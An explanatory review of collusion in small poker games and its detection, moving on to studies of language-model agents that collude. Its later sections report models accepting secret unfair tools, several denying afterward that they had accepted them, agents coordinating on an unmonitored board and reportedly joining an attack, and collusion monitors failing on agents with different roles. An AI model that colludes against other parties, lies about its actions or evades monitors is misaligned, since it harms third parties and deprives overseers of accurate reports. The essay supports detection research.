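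Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found that a player can also move winnings between the other two in an even smaller poker game, provided the pot is large enough. But the details of the four-card game may be a poor guide to larger games. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, found very complex sets of equilibria even in small decks, and the standard four-card game differed in kind from versions with other numbers of cards.

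### What a partner's card is worth

Suppose A and B are partners in the four-card game, and A holds the 3. As far as A knows, the third player, an outsider, is equally likely to hold the 1, 2 or 4, so the chance that the outsider has the 4 is 1/3. Once B secretly shows A their card, that chance falls to 0 if the card is the 4 and rises to 1/2 if it is the 1 or 2.

To see how this affects A's betting, suppose B acts first, A second and the outsider third, and all three start from the equilibrium with β = 0. B and A both check. The outsider always bets with the 4, bets with the 2 half the time, and otherwise checks. If the outsider bets and B folds, A can legitimately conclude that B holds the 1 or the 2, because B would have called with the 4.

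A must now decide whether to call with the 3. Calling costs one chip and could win the four chips in the pot, so it is worthwhile if the outsider is bluffing at least one time in five. There are four possible deals:

| B's card | Outsider's card | Probability that the outsider bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |

The probability of a bluff is therefore (1/2)/(1/2 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 1/5. Both moves give A the same expected payoff, and in equilibrium A calls half the time.

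If A has seen B's card, the decision is easy. When B holds the 1, only the first two deals are possible and the chance of a bluff rises to 1/3, so A should always call. When B holds the 2, the outsider must have the 4, so A should always fold.

When B holds the 1, A loses an average of 1/3 of a chip by calling and a whole chip by folding. This situation arises in 1/16 of all hands, so the shared card is worth 2/3 × 1/16 = 1/24 of a chip per hand. The outsider wins exactly that much in this equilibrium, so using the shared card in this one decision eliminates the outsider's profit, at least until the outsider notices and adapts.

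### Shared cards, soft play and joint plans

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) uses a narrow definition of collusion, in which players make only legal moves but choose them to benefit each other. It classes showing a partner your card as cheating, which means using information or moves that the game does not allow.

One legal method is soft play, in which partners avoid betting against each other. For example, a player with the 4 might check to spare a partner who would have called a bet with the 3. In the reverse method, described by Mazrooei and colleagues, a player raises whenever a partner raises, whatever cards they hold. This makes it more expensive for everyone else to stay in the hand, so the partners win more pots without a showdown.

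Partners can gain more by planning their strategies together. In ex ante coordination, they agree on a joint plan before the deal, then communicate during play only through their ordinary moves. The best joint plan usually requires a random choice that both partners know and the outsider does not.

A simple guessing game shows why. Each partner chooses left or right, and the outsider guesses a side. The partners win one chip if they both choose the same side and the outsider guesses the other. If they always choose left, the outsider learns to guess left, and they win nothing. If each tosses a separate coin, they win only a quarter of the time. If they toss one coin together beforehand and both follow it, they always match and still can't be predicted, so they win half the time. In poker, the coin would choose between complete strategies, such as one in which A does most of the bluffing and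 one in which B does.

Farina and colleagues computed how much a pair can win this way against an outsider who knows their methods but not which plan they drew, and who responds as well as possible. The table gives the pair's combined winnings per hand or round. The last column averages the other three to give the pair's gain when the outsider plays equally often in each seat. Without collusion, players who all used the same set of strategies would average zero.

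| Three-player game | Outsider acts first | Outsider acts second | Outsider acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |
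| Liar's dice, 3-sided dice | 0 | 0.256 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

The four-card row can be compared with the equilibria of Szafron and colleagues, in which the first player loses between 0.021 and 0.031 of a chip per hand. Against two opponents who coordinate, no strategy guarantees the first player a loss smaller than 0.038. A three-player equilibrium protects a player against one opponent changing strategy, but not against two changing together.

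In the third seat, however, an outsider can still win 0.042 (1/24), which is what the third player earns in the equilibrium where β = 0. A pair in the other two seats therefore gains nothing over that equilibrium by planning alone, whereas sharing a single card wiped out the profit of an outsider who did not adapt. Because of this difference, an experiment on collusion between AI agents must specify whether the agents can exchange private information or only agree on a strategy.

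The size of the gain from collusion also varies too much to generalise from one game to another. A larger deck increases the gain in Kuhn poker but reduces it in Leduc. The gain in Leduc with three ranks is about 40 times as large as in four-card Kuhn poker, and Leduc's larger bets explain only part of the difference. However, coordination does produce a gain in almost every game, though not in every seat.

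Good joint plans can also be simple. In Leduc with three ranks and the outsider acting third, Farina and colleagues limited the pair to a few plans. In each plan, one partner followed fixed instructions and the other could still randomise independently. One plan gave the pair 63% of the maximum gain, a random choice between two gave 84%, and a choice among three gave 96%. But finding the best plans is hard. The researchers' algorithm needed more than five minutes for this game, and two earlier algorithms had not finished after six hours. For liar's dice with four-sided dice, even the new algorithm ran out of time in two of the three seats. What a colluding pair could win can therefore be measured exactly only in very small games, as was once true of exploitability.

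### Defining collusion by its payoffs

Colluders can use many different tactics, so a list of suspicious moves will always be incomplete. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, argues that poker sites and financial regulators miss new tactics because their systems look for known patterns. The alternative is to define collusion by its effect on payoffs.

Mazrooei and colleagues also require the cooperation to be deliberate. To build programs that collude, they changed what each partner tries to maximise:

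ûᵢ = uᵢ + λuⱼ

Here uᵢ is the player's own winnings, uⱼ is the partner's, and λ measures how much the player values the partner's winnings. At λ = 0 the player values only their own winnings, and at λ = 1 they value the partner's equally. CFR can then learn to collude without being told how.

A weak payoff-based definition of collusion requires only that the partners earn more together than they would separately, while a strong one also requires that someone else lose as a result. The two are equivalent in a three-player zero-sum game, because the partners' extra winnings can only come from the outsider. They differ in a general-sum game. For example, two delivery firms that share a warehouse may both save money without harming their customers, which would meet only the weak definition. A measure designed for poker, where the partners' joint gain always harms another player, could therefore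 misclassify useful cooperation as collusion in other settings.

Researchers have started to define collusion for broader settings. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) formally define it for learning agents in partially observable stochastic games, a very general class of games in which the situation changes over many steps, partly by chance, and agents may not see all of it. They also present three ways to change a game to make collusion less of a problem, and give theoretical and experimental evidence that these work. *Colosseum* (2026) applies a payoff-based score, called coalition advantage, to groups of language models.

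### The collusion table

To detect collusion from records of play, Mazrooei and colleagues estimate how each player's moves affect everybody's expected winnings. They start with a value function, V, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. If a raise by A increases B's expected result from −1 chip to +0.5, A's raise has helped B by 1.5 chips. The total impact of player *k* on player *j* is

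C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(after the move) − Vⱼ(before the move)]

where the sum covers all of *k*'s moves. The collusion table records this figure for every pair of players, along with the effect of chance. The researchers illustrate it with a single hand:

| Cause | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's moves | −3 | +8 | −5 |
| B's moves | +13 | −6 | −7 |
| C's moves | +1 | +2 | −3 |
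| Chance | −20 | −25 | +45 |
| Result of the hand | −9 | −21 | +30 |

The published table prints C's effect on A as +2, an apparent misprint, since A's result and the paper's own scores require +1.

A and B lost this hand, and C won 30 because of good cards. But A and B each made moves that helped the other at C's expense. A detector based only on winnings would not flag them.

The researchers calculate two scores from the table. The total impact score adds up the effects of both partners' actions on themselves and each other, which for A and B is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures favouritism by comparing how each partner treats the other with how they treat everyone else. A helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20, so the pair's score is 13 + 20 = 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures.

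#### The test in hold'em

No suitable records of human play with known colluders existed, so Mazrooei and colleagues created their own dataset. They used a three-player version of limit Texas hold'em that keeps the full 52-card deck but ends after two of the four betting rounds. With λ = 0.9, the value that worked best, colluders had an average advantage over a normal player of 5.3 big blinds per 100 hands, which is close to a strong professional's edge in no-limit hold'em.

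The researchers then created 14 players, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Two types colluded with each other. One played normally, one defended against collusion only when it was present, and one always defended against it. The last two types were "accidental colluders", which always played as if the person on their right (for one type) or left (for the other) were a partner. Every possible trio played a million hands.

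The strong colluders won about 36 thousandths of a big blind per hand, barely more than the 32 won by the strong normal player, and the weak colluders lost about 12. Winnings alone would therefore have been a poor sign of collusion, and the collusion scores picked out the colluders much better. The table shows the four highest-scoring of the 91 pairs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of about 15.

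| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 | 109.2 |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Weak and strong players who favour the right | 37.5 | 119.6 |
| Strong players who favour the left and the right | 34.9 | 22.0 |

When the researchers replaced the value function with one based on a less skilled strategy, both colluding pairs stayed in the top four. The method evidently doesn't need a perfect estimate of each position's value.

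Neither of the other two pairs in the table had agreed to collude, but one of them had the highest marginal impact score of all. The scores measure the effects of play, whereas collusion by definition requires deliberate cooperation. Likewise, in three-player Kuhn poker, a second player who chooses β = 1/4 to help a partner affects the game in the same way as one who chooses it for no reason. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore present their scores as a way to decide whom to investigate, not as proof of collusion.

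The test was also favourable because the artificial colluders maximised almost exactly the joint winnings that the total impact score measures. Human partners would probably be harder to detect, since they might collude only in large pots or stop when they felt watched.

### The mutual-information test

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for statistical dependence between players' actions instead of effects on their winnings. Their measure is mutual information, which indicates how much one player's action reveals about another's:

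I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every combination of actions. p(x, y) is how often the two players choose actions *x* and *y* together, p(x) is how often the first player chooses *x*, and p(y) is how often the second chooses *y*. If the players act independently, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is also 0.

Suppose two partners play rock-paper-scissors against a third person, and each chooses every move equally often. If they act independently, each of the nine combinations occurs 1/9 of the time. If they always follow a secret shared draw, they always match, and the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they follow the shared draw in half of the rounds and choose independently in the rest, each matching combination occurs 2/9 of the time and each of the other six occurs 1/18 of the time. This gives

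3 × (2/9) × log₂ 2 + 6 × (1/18) × log₂ (1/2) = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a bit

The measure of collusion rises as partners coordinate more, even though each partner's moves look random when viewed alone. Bonjour and colleagues report that it detected different levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version also worked in poker.

Poker is a harder case because honest players' actions are also related. Everyone reacts to the same bets and shared cards, and one player holding an ace makes it less likely that another does. A fair test has to compare a suspected pair with honest players in the same situations. Mutual information also doesn't show who benefits, so two rivals who always respond to each other's moves could score as highly as two partners.

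The test can also miss collusion that involves no variation. Two partners who always play rock have a mutual information of zero, because an observer learns nothing new from either move. Similarly, if the second player in Kuhn poker has settled on β = 1/4, that player bluffs at a fixed rate and need not coordinate each hand with the third player. A collusion table could detect the resulting transfer, given enough hands, because it measures who gains. Mutual information, by contrast, can reveal a secret shared draw without anyone knowing the payoffs.

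### What fails outside a closed game

Both tests are easier to apply in poker than in most real settings. A collusion table needs a value function, which requires known payoffs. Anyone can count the chips in a poker pot, but an outside observer rarely knows a seller's costs or the lowest price the seller would accept. Without these, the observer can't calculate how much one seller's decision helped another. Mutual information doesn't require known payoffs, but it does require actions that an observer can sort into categories and count, which is much harder with emails or contract clauses than with folds and raises.

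Repetition is a problem for both. Mazrooei and colleagues found that 100,000 hands per trio were enough for the colluders to stand out, and noted that online professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year. But every pair sat in 12 different trios, so each score drew on 1.2 million hands, which would take two professionals about three years of playing at the same table.

Online games may provide much less evidence of collusion. Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, studied a game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Videos had shown opposing teams avoiding fights with each other, a form of soft play, so that they could finish first and second. The main dataset covered 173,603 players over three days. Even pairs of opponents who had met often enough to study had shared an average of only 4.6 matches.

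Because there were so few meetings, Greige and colleagues looked for signs of collusion instead of trying to estimate the value of each move. The signs were that two opponents landed close together, finished with similar ranks, knew each other and kept appearing in the same matches. An algorithm then picked out the most unusual pairs. These signs depend on knowledge of this particular game, which the collusion table was meant to make unnecessary.

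A larger population also produces more coincidences that could be mistaken for collusion. Greige and colleagues calculate that two unrelated teams have a probability of 0.00094 of finishing next to each other in the top ten in three matches out of five. Among 110,000 pairs, about 100 would do so by chance. The true number would probably be higher, since good teams tend to finish near the top and therefore near each other.

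Both tests also assume that each player keeps a stable identity, but a person can open a new account, and a company can replace an AI agent or run many copies of it. Two copies of one model may act alike because they had the same training, which would raise their mutual information without any agreement between them. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on adapting safeguards from human institutions, lists attribution (working out who is responsible) among the open challenges for AI.

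Colluders outside poker may also need a reason to keep their agreement. Farina and colleagues treat the two colluding players as a team with a common payoff, so neither gains by cheating the other. Competitors who keep their own profits can gain by cheating, and may cooperate only because they fear later punishment, which is impossible within a single hand of poker.

Greige and colleagues had fewer than 100 confirmed colluders, too few to train a detector on known cases. Their system therefore lists suspects for the game's designers to examine by hand, and they consider it better to miss some colluders than to ban an innocent player.

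## Do language models that collude in card games collude in other tasks?

Researchers built the colluding programs in the hold'em tests to value a partner's winnings. With a language model, researchers can instead offer a chance to collude and see whether the model accepts. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) did this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, using one game about bluffing with cards and another about sharing a resource.

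The card game, Liar's Bar, poses a problem similar to poker's. Each of four players holds five cards, and one rank is the target for the round. A player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they all have the target rank. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers, so the risk of elimination rises from 1/6 on the first pull to certainty on the sixth. A challenge, like a call in Kuhn poker, is the only way to catch a bluff.

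In Cleanup, four players move around a grid and earn one point for every apple they collect. Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and a player earns nothing for cleaning it. A player can also "zap" a neighbour, who then cannot move or collect apples for five steps. Everyone sees the whole grid, so players have no hidden information to bluff about, as they do in poker.

### Who accepts a secret advantage?

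In the standard offer, a player learns of a secret tool that would be unfair to the others. The two tools are a private channel for messaging a partner and a strategic hint that only the two partners see. A player who accepts chooses a partner, who can also refuse, and neither is penalised for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in neutral words. They still made clear that access was private and exclusive, but did not call it unfair or mention fighting other players. With this wording, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted. Four newer models, tested with the rules of Liar's Bar, also accepted more often under neutral wording, except where they already accepted every time. The table gives acceptance rates.

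| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hint, "unfair" | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten other models in the first test | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

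Removing only the word "unfair", or only the mention of the game's designer, did not change Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals. An explicit ethical warning cut acceptance among the eight larger models to between 0% and 16%, whereas neutral wording increased acceptance. Someone offering a harmful tool would have no reason to include such a warning.

A model might accept a neutrally worded offer only because it accepts any offer worded that way. To check this, Zeng and Rudzicz neutrally described two harmless tools that were open to every player. Qwen2.5-72B never accepted either tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one 37% of the time and never accepted the other. This rules out blanket agreement, but it also makes the acceptance rates harder to interpret, because Qwen2.5-72B had always accepted similar harmless tools when the offer stressed that they were fair. An acceptance rate therefore partly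 reflects wording that has nothing to do with collusion.

It is also debatable whether accepting such a tool in a game is wrong. A player could reasonably treat anything the designer offers as part of the rules, just as poker players accept bluffing. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that acceptance barely changed for most models when the offer no longer mentioned the designer. However, the task was still recognisably a game. The aim of winning also affected some models. Without an instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models behaved as before.

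An agent that accepts a hint offer forms an alliance only if its chosen partner also agrees. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of the hint offers it accepted, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of those offers led to an alliance. Whether agents collude in a mixed group therefore depends on which other models are present, which can't be learned by testing one model alone.

After the four newer models had accepted a tool, Zeng and Rudzicz also asked them whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 trials with the secret tools, the model denied it, and in 65 of those it kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the model's own report. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a secret tool in that situation, but it usually denied accepting harmless tools too. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never denied accepting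 harmless ones, though the comparison included only 13 acceptances of harmless tools. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool. Investigators should therefore check system records instead of asking the agents.

### The same tools in two games

The tests of actual play used only four small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each Liar's Bar run had 50 games, with the offer made at game 20. Each Cleanup run had 20 games, with either the channel offered at game 5 or the hint given at game 10. Each condition had three runs.

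In Liar's Bar, the challenge rate of partners with the private channel fell from 0.976 to 0.307, while the same two models stayed at 0.96 in runs without a tool. Their bluffing rate rose only a little, from 0.439 to 0.514. Of the 1,869 private messages, 74% contained an agreement not to challenge and 80% shared information about the sender's cards. The partners combined soft play with showing each other their hands, two methods that also work in poker.

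The challenge rate also fell from 0.850 to 0.495 when partners received the hint. However, the hint included advice to spare their partner, so this result mainly shows that they followed it. The results from the channel are better evidence because the agents wrote their own agreements.

The table shows average scores per player and game, before and after the partners received the tool.

| Game and tool | Partners, before | Partners, after | Other players, before | Other players, after |
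|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.88 | 21.89 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The gap between the partners and the other players widened in both games. Zeng and Rudzicz measure this with an equality score, where 1 means that all players score the same. In Liar's Bar, equality was 0.741 without a tool and 0.595 with the channel. In Cleanup, it was 0.937 without a tool and 0.670 with the channel. The channel affected equality more than the hint did in both games.

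In Liar's Bar, the gap between the partners and the other players widened because the partners gained a great deal, while the others lost nothing. In Cleanup, it widened mainly because the other players lost almost everything; the partners gained little or nothing.

Zeng and Rudzicz define collusion by its payoffs, requiring the partners to gain and the other players to lose, and they conclude that both games meet the definition. The figures only partly support this, because they clearly show only the partners' gain in Liar's Bar and only the other players' loss in Cleanup. In Liar's Bar, the other players averaged 3.06 points after the channel opened, compared with 3.89 in runs without a tool, but the difference was almost the same before it opened (2.99 and 3.90). In Cleanup, the partners averaged 5.87 points after the channel opened, and the same two models averaged 5.96 without a tool.

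The scoring rules probably explain the difference. Unlike poker, Liar's Bar is not zero-sum. It awards two points for letting an honest claim pass, so partners who stop challenging can earn more without taking anything from the others. With the channel, the four players' combined score rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level.

In Cleanup, the combined harvest fell by about half. Before the channel opened, the two players outside the partnership did most of the cleaning. They spent 31% of their actions on it, compared with 3% for the partners. After the channel opened, they almost stopped cleaning, so the river probably became too dirty for many apples to grow. The partners zapped just as often as before, in about 65% of their actions, but most likely stopped aiming at each other and kept the other two players frozen.

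Pairs of models therefore used a private channel to seek an advantage relative to other players in both Liar's Bar, which has hidden cards, and Cleanup, which does not. Their tactics differed between the games, and so did the distribution of gains and losses. An investigator who had learned from Liar's Bar to look for unusually high winnings would have missed the collusion in Cleanup.

This is still a narrow basis for comparison. The partners were not the same two models in both games, and games within a run shared a history, so Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory. They also did not observe how the larger models would have used the tools they accepted.

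The researchers also gave the agents a ready-made tool and explained its purpose. Agents do not always need such help. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unmonitored board. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, around 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

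### When agents plan to collude but do not act on it

The agents in *Colosseum* divide software tasks among engineers, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, and are all instructed to maximise one joint score. The tasks are small enough for the researchers to compute the best possible joint score, so they can measure regret, which is how far the group falls short of it. Like exploitability in small poker games, regret is an exact distance from a computed optimum, but here the optimum is what the group could achieve by cooperating.

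Regret for the whole group does not show who benefited. The researchers therefore calculate a separate regret for each agent, which is how much more that agent could have earned by changing only its own choice:

δᵢ = max rᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x)

Here *x* is the set of choices the agents made, x₋ᵢ is everyone's choices except agent *i*'s, and rᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the joint score. The maximum covers all of agent *i*'s possible choices x′ᵢ. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose two partners have taken the tasks that suit them best and could gain nothing by switching, while each of the other four agents could have earned 3 points more. The coalition advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

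Another language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers tested nineteen models, first with a single public channel and then with an additional private channel between two agents. The private channel was the only change in one version, while in the other the two agents were also instructed to maximise their combined reward.

| Change from the test with only a public channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
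|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher for collusion | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers conclude that many models collude without instructions once they have a private channel. The 11 models that moved up are weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about equally likely to move up or down, and at least 11 of 19 would move up about one time in three. The effect of the instruction is much clearer, because at least 15 would move up by chance only about one time in a hundred.

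An extra channel also helps with honest coordination. In one exchange the researchers quote, an agent uses the private channel only to suggest that the pair choose different tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate. A test that gave two agents an extra public channel would help separate these effects.

The agents' messages predicted their actions poorly. Across the nineteen models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it, both too close to zero to mean much with so few models. In many cases, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that did not help the coalition.

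Sometimes the agents could not carry out their plan. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, but those made up only of departments often failed because they had fewer useful moves. In the software task, when partners tried to influence their colleagues by claiming authority or trading favours, both sometimes took the same attractive job and incurred a penalty. In the worst cases, this raised the coalition's regret to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion.

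A study that counts only messages would include these failed plans and overstate the damage. It would also miss agents that favour each other without discussing it, which the researchers believe happened in many of the tests without an instruction. A study that counts only actions can mistake helpful coordination for collusion, and it misses agents that tried to collude but lacked the skill or opportunity. Those failed attempts could be an early warning, since a more capable model might succeed with the same plan.

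Plans may also be easier to carry out in card games than in other tasks. Partners in Liar's Bar can keep a promise not to challenge by doing nothing, and challenges did fall sharply when partners made these agreements. Partners in a hospital have to find a schedule that benefits them while other agents make their own choices. Agents that agree to collude may therefore succeed less often in other tasks than in Liar's Bar.

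Acceptance rates have the same limitation. A model that accepts a secret tool has only stated a choice, and six of the ten models that accepted both tools in the standard offer never had the chance to use them in play.

### Do collusion detectors work in new settings?

If messages and actions can both mislead, a monitor could instead examine the models' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise collusion in committee discussions where some agents had private instructions to work against the group's task. The probes were similar to those that recovered hidden cards in the enlarged Kuhn poker. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on a blackjack game in which one player secretly helped another, and on tasks such as code review and news writing.

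They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. At the blackjack table, the best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. For comparison, a Claude Sonnet model that read only the public conversation caught 11 of 20 collusive runs, even when given examples from the probes' training data.

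The near-perfect scores make the approach look somewhat better than it is, because Rose and colleagues chose the best method after seeing the results. No method was best across all the models and tasks, and someone monitoring a new system would have to choose one in advance.

Molinari and Bettineschi tested the probes and their own method, which needs no examples labelled as collusive. It flags two agents whose internal states share concepts more strongly with each other than with those of the other agents. It works only if all the agents are copies of the same model. The table gives average AUROC over four models. For the committee discussions, the probes were tested on subject areas that were not in their training data.

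| Test setting | Probes trained on labelled examples | Comparison of agents, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Tasks with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

The detectors lost no accuracy going from committees to a card game, but their accuracy fell sharply when the agents had different jobs, such as a developer and three reviewers. In those tasks, the probes' scores ranged from 0.646 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.799 for Qwen3-32B, and the method without labels did little better than guessing.

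Molinari and Bettineschi explain that honest agents with related jobs can look like a colluding pair because they share ideas that the other agents do not. Their method also had only one observation of each agent in these tasks, compared with three in the committees and seven at the blackjack table. Having fewer observations cannot be the whole explanation, because the method still scored 0.781 on the committee discussions after a single round.

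Collusion is therefore unusually easy to detect in a card game, because the players have similar roles and the detector can observe them for many rounds. Success at blackjack is weak evidence that a detector would work on a team of agents with different jobs. The probes in these results were also trained on committees and tested on cards. Training on blackjack and testing on code review would show more directly whether a card game provides good training data for detectors.

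When the method without labels flagged a collusive committee run, it split the four agents into the correct two pairs 99% of the time, but it could not identify which pair was colluding.

The colluders in these scenarios were also told to collude, so a detector may be responding partly to the instruction. Molinari and Bettineschi found words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the internal states of 86 of 100 colluding agents before they replied, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. The instruction to mislead others could account for much of that difference, whether or not the agents then followed it.

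Rose and colleagues therefore also tested their detectors in environments built by other researchers, where collusion had arisen without instructions. The detectors generalised only partly to these environments. In one of them, the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that read only their messages would have missed almost all of the collusion.

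## Does collusion in card games predict price collusion in markets?

Two colluding poker players win chips from a third player, usually within one hand. Sellers who collude on prices profit at their customers' expense, but each seller can also gain by undercutting the high price and taking customers from the rest. Their agreement, spoken or unspoken, therefore lasts only if cheating today leads to lower profits later.

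### How patient colluding sellers must be

Suppose two sellers charge a high price in every period until one undercuts the other, and both charge the competitive price from then on. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period while both keep the price high, *D* its profit in the period when it undercuts the other, and *N* its profit per period under competition. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a period later. A patient seller has a δ close to 1.

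A seller that never cheats earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

A seller that cheats at once earns *D* in the first period and *N* in every later one:

D + δN/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and therefore

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With D = 18, C = 10 and N = 4, collusion can last only if the discount factor, δ, is at least 8/14, or about 0.57. At δ = 0.5, a seller who keeps to the agreement earns 20 in total and one who cheats earns 22. At δ = 0.6, the totals are 25 and 24.

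Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same condition and note that both sellers have to meet it. They also consider a seller whose rival notices cheating only with probability ρ. The condition then becomes

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

If the rival notices half the time, the required discount factor in the example rises to 8/11, or 0.73. If the rival never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

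These conditions make collusion possible but don't guarantee it, because charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Experiments are needed to determine whether pricing programs reach the high price without an agreement.

### Pricing programs in a two-seller market

Most of these experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. In each period, two sellers, each with a unit cost of $1, set their prices at the same time. A formula then determines how many buyers choose each product and how many buy nothing. A cheaper product attracts more buyers, but never all of them.

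As with Kuhn poker, researchers can solve this market exactly. With 100 potential buyers, each seller earns about $22 per period at the competitive price of $1.47. At the monopoly price of $1.92, which maximises joint profit, each earns about $34. If one seller charges $1.92, the other can earn the most, about $41, by undercutting to $1.66. The patience condition for the monopoly price is therefore 0.39, far below the 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, so patient sellers have a strong reason to keep prices high.

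The buyers' loss is also larger than the sellers' gain, whereas in poker the two would be equal. When the price rises from the competitive to the monopoly level, the two sellers together gain about $23 per period, while buyers lose about $39 in surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they pay.

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices, learning by trial and error how much profit each price brings. Without being instructed to collude, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods. However, such programs need very long training. Keppo and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, considered a program trained only when its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which would take 274 years for a shop that set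 one price a day.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the same market. In each period, the model received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for its next turn, and set a price. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and it could not send messages.

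All the instructions asked the model to maximise long-run profit. One version repeated this aim, while the other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Each version had 21 runs of 300 periods. Over the last 50 periods, the version that mentioned undercutting led to average prices of $1.69 and average profits of about $29. The version that repeated the aim led to even higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level.

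Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the version that had led to the higher prices. The average price was $1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The average profit was about $27, which is only 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. Like GPT-4, GPT-5.2 priced well above the competitive level, but it earned less from doing so.

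#### Is it collusion or reluctance to cut prices?

Under Fish and colleagues' broad definition, learning algorithms collude whenever they produce prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to. Such prices could come from a threat of punishment, as in the patience condition, or from models that simply avoid cutting prices.

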